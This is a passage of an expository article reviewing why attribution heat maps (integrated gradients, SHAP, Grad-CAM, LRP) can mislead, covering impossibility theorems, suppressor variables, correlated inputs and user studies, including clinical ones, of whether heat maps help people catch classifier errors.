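Suppose a network's score either rises or falls as one pixel's value increases through a small range around its current value, and a user must decide which from the attributions alone. Two numbers measure how well a decision rule works. They are its chance of recognising a network whose score rises and its chance of recognising one whose score falls, each for the network on which the rule does worst. A coin toss gets 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "rising" gets 1 and 0. The theorem is that for certain attribution methods the two numbers never add up to more than 1, so no rule for reading the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

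The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness was one of the axioms for integrated gradients. The linearity condition means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's attribution depends only on that pixel's function.

The result also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question, as black does for any pixel that is not nearly black. It further assumes that the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with linear pieces further away. ReLU networks of a reasonable size meet this second condition because they consist of linear pieces.

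A single pixel is enough to see how the proof works. Let its value be 2, the baseline 0, and the range of interest 1 to 3. Here are three functions a network could compute:

| Function | From 0 to 1 | From 1 to 3 | Score at 2 | Score at 0 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3x | 4 − x | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 − x | x | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With only one pixel, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 2 minus the score at 0. A and B have the same attribution, but slightly brightening the pixel raises A's score and lowers B's. A and C are identical near the image but have different attributions. The general proof likewise keeps any chosen behaviour near the image and changes the function's slope farther away until the score at the baseline gives the desired attribution. Linearity extends this to many pixels, because one can add up such functions,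 one per pixel. More generally, someone can change a heat map without changing the prediction.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient if the range is small enough, because the gradient measures the slope at the image, which is sensitivity, rather than contribution relative to a baseline.

### Do the worst cases matter?

The guarantee has to hold for every network in the set, even one that behaves like function B, but training may produce only well-behaved networks. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not rule this out, and they offer two kinds of evidence against it.

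The first is a result about averages. They take functions of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, and compare the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. The two disagree for between 25% and 50% of the functions. (The proof needs a baseline that averages zero, a condition missing from the statement.)

The second is a set of experiments on trained networks. The image networks were trained on handwritten digits, items of clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and reached average accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80%. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and picked 20 test images. They sampled ten pixels and changed each by up to 10% of its range in both directions. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the pixel gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually much.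 Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. So did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. On data in tables, such as credit applications, those three sometimes did much better.

These results show that the failure isn't confined to contrived functions. They are weaker evidence that completeness and linearity cause it, because methods without those properties failed on images too. The tests also concern single pixels, which few users care about individually. Rao and colleagues found that blurring integrated gradients maps made them better at locating the right photograph in a grid, so a map may be informative about areas even if its individual values are not.

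As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the network. If there is a known limit on how fast the score can change, any sizeable effect must extend over a minimum share of the pixel's range, so enough random samples will probably find it. They calculate that if ten watermark pixels are each varied by 5%, about 20,000 runs would detect an output change of more than 1% in over 90% of cases, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels varied independently, which rules out this approach for whole images. But adding or removing a complete watermark is a single edit, which a few runs can test.

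### Credit for a pixel that carries no information

Even a correct account of what a network computes can mislead. Suppose a network has to tell two classes apart, and a signal of +1 or −1 marks the class. Pixel x1 lies on the object and records the signal plus the lighting in the room. Pixel x2 lies on the wall behind it and records only the lighting:

x1 = signal + lighting

x2 = lighting

In this example, pixel x1 records the signal plus the lighting, and pixel x2 records a wall that shows only the lighting. The best model computes x1 − x2, which removes the lighting and recovers the signal. If the signal is 1 and the lighting is 3, the pixels are 4 and 3 and the score is 1. Gradient times input, the basic rule of LRP, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give the map (4, −3). The map assigns −3 to x2, even though x2 alone cannot distinguish the classes because the wall is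 equally bright for both.

Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor. Its weight can be larger in magnitude than the informative pixel's. If the wall reflects half as much light, so that x2 = lighting/2, the best model becomes x1 − 2·x2.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for a slightly more general problem of this kind, in which two inputs share correlated noise. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all assigned importance to the suppressor, and so did pixel flipping. Deleting x2 leaves the lighting in x1 uncorrected and makes the classifier worse, so a deletion test gives a higher score to a map that marks x2 as important. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found in experiments that many popular methods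 do poorly when suppressors are present.

The methods that gave the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero all use statistics of the training data. The simplest, Pattern, computes the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the lighting example, the output equals the signal, which is unrelated to the lighting, so x2 gets 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a method that reduces the attribution given to suppressors in nonlinear models.

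The data are needed to tell whether x2 is evidence or merely a correction. Training could produce the same function, x1 − x2, from different images, in which the two pixels vary independently and a bright x2 is evidence against the class. The network, the image and the score would be the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must produce the same map.

### Error or correct report?

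Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider it a failure when a method marks suppressors as important. They propose, as a minimum requirement, that any input marked as important should have a statistical association with the label. Otherwise, they argue, people cannot draw the conclusions they want from an explanation. Suppose an explanation of a hiring model marks an applicant's sex as important. The model may be exploiting that information or using it to remove the influence of sex from other inputs, and the two cases call for opposite responses.

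The contrary view is that an explanation of a model should report what the model does. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They compared two versions of Shapley values that fill in missing inputs differently. One fills them in without regard to the known inputs, so only inputs the model uses can get credit. The other fills in values that usually accompany the known ones, which spreads credit to correlated inputs. In a model of five-year mortality, the second version gave credit to body mass index, although the model did not use it.

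Each version did better at a different task. The first was more useful to loan applicants who wanted a different decision, because changing the inputs it ranked highest reduced their predicted risk of default much more. The second was better for biology, because it recovered more of the 40 genes (out of 1,000) that determined a simulated drug response.

Neither version solves the suppressor problem. If the lighting varies so much that x1 alone reveals almost nothing about the class, the second version gives each pixel about half the score, because only the two pixels together reveal the class.

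Much of the disagreement is about what it means to change x2. Editing that pixel in the image file changes the score, but turning up the lamp changes both pixels and leaves the score the same. Haufe and colleagues are thinking of the lamp when they question whether such a model "uses" x2 at all, though they accept that most attribution methods aim only to find the inputs a model uses. A heat map computed without the training data can describe only the effect of editing the file. As a description of that effect, the credit it gives x2 is correct, but it is a mistake to treat that credit as evidence about the label.

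In photographs, the weather or an object in front of the one being classified could act as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues point out that a translucent watermark could too, if the network uses the visible mark to subtract it from the animal underneath. It is harder to say how often this happens. The proofs use linear models and a suppressor unrelated to the label, but Wilming and colleagues expect real suppressors to be at least weakly related to it.

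### Correlated pixels and equally good networks

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Suppose two neighbours, x1 and x2, are equal in every image. Three networks that compute 2·x1, 2·x2 and x1 + x2 then give identical scores for all images. For an image in which both pixels are 1, their maps are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Each map correctly describes its own network, but none can show which pixel matters for the task.

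*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a theorem about this problem for rankings of inputs by their overall importance. If inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each trained model, stable across retraining, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, and does not refer to conservation.

If two inputs are interchangeable in the data, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking of the inputs must therefore change between the runs. A stable ranking, which stays the same, is wrong about one of the models unless it declares a tie, which makes it incomplete. The researchers verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

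They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. To stabilize the rankings, they average the importance values over many retrained models. With at least 25 models, the order changed less than 1% of the time. However, averaging produces ties between interchangeable inputs, and the result no longer explains a particular decision by any one network.

Another option is to give credit to groups of inputs. In the example with equal pixels, the pair gets a credit of 2 in all three networks. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) takes this approach and proves that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It presents this as a stronger result than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which it describes as a statement about complex models. That description seems too narrow, because functions A, B and C are simple and the theorem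 requires only that the set of possible networks be rich, not that any one of them be complicated.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied the same problem in real image networks. They wanted to know whether heat maps could reveal which cues people rely on when judging how authentic AI-generated pictures look. They took six pretrained networks, kept their layers fixed, and trained a small network on top of each to predict people's average authenticity ratings for 1,367 pictures, repeating the training ten times for each network.

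The correlations between predictions and ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Because the raters disagreed, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.8. Heat maps from the ten versions of one network were similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for Grad-CAM. Agreement between maps from different networks was generally weak, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. For maps made by masking small patches, the correlations between networks were close to zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

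The VGG networks had mostly learned to recognize technical quality, which tended to be high in pictures that looked authentic. After the researchers removed the part of the ratings that quality could explain, the VGG predictions had almost no relation to authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. EfficientNetB3 predicted the original ratings slightly less well than either VGG network, but it had learned more about authenticity.

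Some of these figures should be read with caution. The ten versions of each network shared the same fixed layers, which makes their agreement less impressive. Patch masking produces noisy maps, and noise lowers correlations. The networks also left much of the variation in the ratings unexplained, so they may have relied on different cues, in which case their maps should differ. That last point supports the researchers' main conclusion that a heat map explains at best one network, and that a network can predict people's judgements well without reaching them the way people do.

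### Where, but not what

Suppose a network estimates age from photographs of faces, and its heat maps for a small child, a young adult and an old person all highlight the eyes. The network must have found different evidence there each time, but the maps show only where the evidence is. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use this example in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* to show what an ordinary map leaves out. Similarly, a map for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, highlights the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but doesn't show whether their colour, their shape or both led to the decision.

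Their method, concept relevance propagation, divides an LRP map according to the features inside the network:

1. Pass relevance back from the class score to a chosen layer, as in LRP.
2. Keep the relevance of one filter in that layer and set the relevance of all the others to zero.
3. Pass what is left down to the pixels, which gives a heat map for that filter alone.

In the two-pixel network, this splits the basic rule's map of (5, 0) into (1, 2) for h1 and (4, −2) for h2, which shows the opposite effects of x2.

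These maps still don't show what a filter responds to. To find out, the researchers search a collection for the images in which the filter was most relevant to the class, which are not always the ones that activate it most strongly. They crop each image to the part the filter used, and a person looks at the crops and names the filter, for example "fur".

For the flicker, the most relevant filter responded to a dotted texture on the bird's body. The example images for another filter were all red, which suggests that colour mattered, and its map highlighted a red stripe in the tail feathers. A filter for black eyes was also relevant, although such eyes also occur in pictures of cats and dogs. The same procedure can trace how a filter depends on filters in lower layers. In a picture of a bee-eater, a filter for "animal on branch" depended on lower-layer filters for horizontal wood and colourful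 feathers.

This is a real improvement on a single map, but only a partial answer. People choose the names, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that these are subjective. A filter may also respond to several unrelated things, and then a single name for it will be misleading. The maps also depend on the choice of LRP rule, so all the earlier disagreements about how to divide credit apply to each filter's map as well.

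### How the parts combine

A heat map also leaves out how the network combined the evidence. Consider three networks that look for two parts of an animal, and score 0 if neither is there and 1 if both are:

| Network | Only part 1 | Only part 2 | Both parts | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both parts | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Needs either part | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Adds half a point for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

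All three networks produce the same heat map for an image that contains both parts. If something hides one of the parts, the first network fails, the second is unaffected and the third loses half its score. Removing each part in turn would distinguish these three networks. But with many parts, there are too many combinations to test, and tests on some images do not guarantee how a network will behave on others.

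Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a network, tries to close this gap. In the first of the three networks, an analyst might find a unit that is active only when both parts are present, and could switch it off to check whether the score depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attribution as useful for deciding where to look and for debugging, but insufficient for explaining the internal computation. Newer tools include sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into thousands of features that are each meant to have one meaning, and methods that search for the small group of components responsible for a behaviour.

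Such tools have a similar problem. Barez and colleagues report that many features extracted by sparse autoencoders may play no causal role, and that an analysis can identify one real pathway while missing others that produce the same behaviour. Using these tools also takes far more time and computation than making a heat map, and becomes harder as networks grow.

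## Whether heat maps help people judge a classifier

A heat map that leaves out much of a network's calculation could still help people with a practical task, such as noticing a wrong label. Researchers test this with experiments in which only some participants see heat maps.

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how much people believe the classifier, or how confident they feel in their own answers. Task accuracy is how often they get the right answer. Error detection is how often they overrule the classifier when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier is right on 60 of 100 images. A person who accepts 50 of the classifier's right answers and corrects 20 of its wrong ones scores 70%. If seeing heat maps leads this person to accept every answer, trust goes up, accuracy falls to 60% and error detection falls to zero.

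### Predicting the network's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heat maps help people learn how a network behaves. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks. After screening, each task had about 30 people in each of eight groups. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Six groups saw heat maps while studying, with a different method for each group, and one group saw none. A control group saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching areas without using the network. Nobody saw a map while predicting.

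The first network separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People without maps predicted its answers correctly 62% of the time on average, compared with 82% for those who had seen Grad-CAM maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. The control maps did not help, so the benefit came from information about the network, not just from having something extra to look at.

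The second task used leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The plain gradient, one of the least useful methods for the huskies, raised people's accuracy from 75% to 85%. The third task used two kinds of fox, with half the images misclassified. People achieved 60% accuracy without maps, and no method improved on that.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because the highlighted areas looked too similar in the two classes. Knowing that the network used the ears is little help if the viewer can't tell what about them mattered. Across the three tasks, methods were less useful when the areas they highlighted looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks. Deletion scores did not predict which methods would help people.

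### Judging whether a label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested a more direct use of heat maps, helping people decide whether a classifier's label is right. They showed 320 people photographs with ResNet-34's label and confidence score, and asked whether each label was correct. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from extremal perturbation (which searches for the small area that best preserves the class score), or a map from an object detector that had no access to the classifier. Instead of a map, the last group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Each person answered 30 scored questions about either general ImageNet photographs or dog breeds.

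| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on ImageNet. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the similar images than with the confidence score alone. The test contained many more errors than usual, because a third of the images were ordinary mistakes and another third had been altered to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, better than any group did on the dog images.

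The results look better for heat maps when the unaltered images are counted in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence level was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the score reached 84.8%, and the best heat-map group reached 88.8%. But people shown the object detector's maps also beat the rule by at least 6 percentage points, so a map can help without containing any information about the classifier. On the dogs, the rule reached 81.1%, more than people with the score alone or with any heat map. People shown similar training images reached 82.9%.

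In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured separately whether people believed predictions and whether they could detect errors, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a Grad-CAM map for a prediction about a bird, without the species name, and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 72.4% of correct predictions and 67.2% of incorrect ones.

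These figures show how little a convincing map reveals. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a prediction is right, given that its map convinced the viewer, is

(0.8 × 0.724) / (0.8 × 0.724 + 0.2 × 0.672) ≈ 0.81.

An unconvincing map lowers the chance only to 0.77.

In another task, participants saw maps for four possible species and had to choose the correct one. When the network was right, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. When it was wrong, they chose correctly only 26.4% of the time. But when asked which species the network had predicted, they identified 53.6% of its wrong predictions. The maps therefore gave people some idea of the network's prediction, but almost no help in finding the correct species when that prediction was wrong.

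In both studies, the localisation scores that researchers use to rank heat maps had little or no relation to how well people did.

### Why trust can rise on its own

People tend to find a heat map convincing when it highlights something sensible. A network that misclassifies a dog's breed is usually still responding to the dog, so its map can look as sensible as one for a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heat maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right. The map doesn't show what the network detected in the fur or ears, or what the true breed looks like, and the viewer needs to know both to catch the mistake.

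Confidence can therefore grow without judgement improving. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that persuasive explanations can create, even when the advice is wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an AI system's explanation separately from that of its answer. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing either an occlusion heat map or a written explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. These averages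 combine heat maps with written explanations, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase came from the maps.

A second experiment compared five groups of 20 people on puzzles where the AI was right 60% of the time. People without AI scored 24.6%. The groups that saw its answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding a heat map, a written explanation or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference. Accepting every answer would have scored 60%. The group with probabilities corrected the largest share of errors, 37.5%, compared with 16.2% for the group with written explanations. The differences in error correction were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

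Heat maps don't always increase trust. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, the maps made people slightly less willing to recommend dog classifiers that relied on shortcuts. But people may value explanations more than the explanations' performance justifies. Participants in the studies by Kim and colleagues said they would choose a classifier without explanations over one with them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

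### Agreement with experts' markings

Medical researchers often compare heat maps with areas doctors have marked. In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from X-rays, a study described in Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*.

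Poor overlap with a radiologist's outline is a good reason not to use heat maps to find the exact outline of a disease, but it doesn't prove that the maps misrepresent the network. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) gives the example of an enlarged heart. A radiologist outlines the whole heart, but a network may need only its edges, in which case a correct map would overlap poorly with the outline. Good overlap doesn't prove that a map is right either, since the network may have relied on something outside the marked area.

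In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) compared heat maps with pathologists' markings and with the behaviour of three convolutional networks that detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph node slides. To measure overlap with the markings, da Silva divided the area shared by the map and the marking by the total area covered by either. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. The table gives the average overlap for the most accurate network and a deletion score averaged over all three networks. Higher values are better for both.

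| Method | Overlap with markings | Deletion score (AOPC) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three segmentations | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

A hospital would choose Grad-CAM++ if it prioritized agreement with pathologists, and SHAP if it prioritized the deletion test. The maps also differed from one another. Da Silva compared them using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 means identical areas. The averages for different pairs of methods ranged from 0.52 to 0.71.

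Da Silva treats the higher values as evidence that the methods found features the networks used, and suggests showing pathologists the areas where several methods agree. That evidence is weak because different methods can share the same bias. The overlap scores also include only tumour patches that the networks classified correctly, so they do not show whether a map would help someone recognise a mistake. No pathologists used the maps to make a diagnosis, and da Silva considers such a study necessary before anyone claims the maps are ready for clinical use.

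### Clinicians reading with heat maps

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, including 37 with attribution maps. Thirty-three of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight of the 51 to have a low risk of bias. Of the 33 studies that directly measured trust or confidence, 24 found an increase, and of the 34 that directly measured decisions, 23 found an improvement. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice, and two of those found that they did.

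These counts cover all kinds of explanation, and some of the studies compared AI plus an explanation with no AI at all, so the improvement may come entirely from the prediction. One of the better studies avoided this problem by having 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three steps. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad map was added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that clinicians made to their decisions because of the explanations were for the worse.

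Other studies in the review found no benefit or even harm. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate with heat maps and predictions than with predictions alone. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when the AI display included location maps and other details than when they used the simplest display. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. Because the physicians saw both together, this study cannot isolate the effect of the maps.

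*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 images, always first without and then with Grad-CAM maps. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%, but some of the improvement may come from reading the same images twice. The experiment also did not include a reading with only the classifier's prediction.

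The evidence on error detection is less encouraging. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. Heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions, even with added numerical information. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so a noisy attribution method cannot explain the result.

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) shows how marking a location can improve accuracy and still make the system's errors harder to notice. Three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes drawn by an AI system. When the system had found the abnormality, the boxes raised their accuracy by 13 to 22 percentage points. In about a dozen cases where it had missed one, two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes, but the third's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 16.7%. The samples are small,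 and boxes are simpler than heat maps, but an average over all cases would have hidden the third radiologist's drop in accuracy.

### Where people did benefit

Heat maps helped most clearly on the husky and wolf task, where the network relied on a visible cue and participants saw examples before predicting its answers. Participants could learn a general pattern, such as the network's reliance on snow, which is easier than deciding whether one particular answer is wrong. Prior knowledge probably matters too. Most people can check a label such as "teapot", but few know enough about dog breeds to check those labels, which may be why people did better than the confidence rule on general photographs but usually not on dogs.

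Explanations that give people something to compare have also had some success. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that similar training images help because they can expose a mismatch. If every example of the predicted bird has blue and orange feathers and the bird in the photograph doesn't, the viewer has a reason to reject the label. Comparing doesn't help when the two classes look nearly identical, as with many of the altered dog pictures.

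Two small medical studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues used comparison more deliberately. In one, showing 16 clinicians similar past cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, showing ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis improved their accuracy and made their trust better match the quality of the advice. An ordinary heat map for the predicted class doesn't present the evidence against that class.
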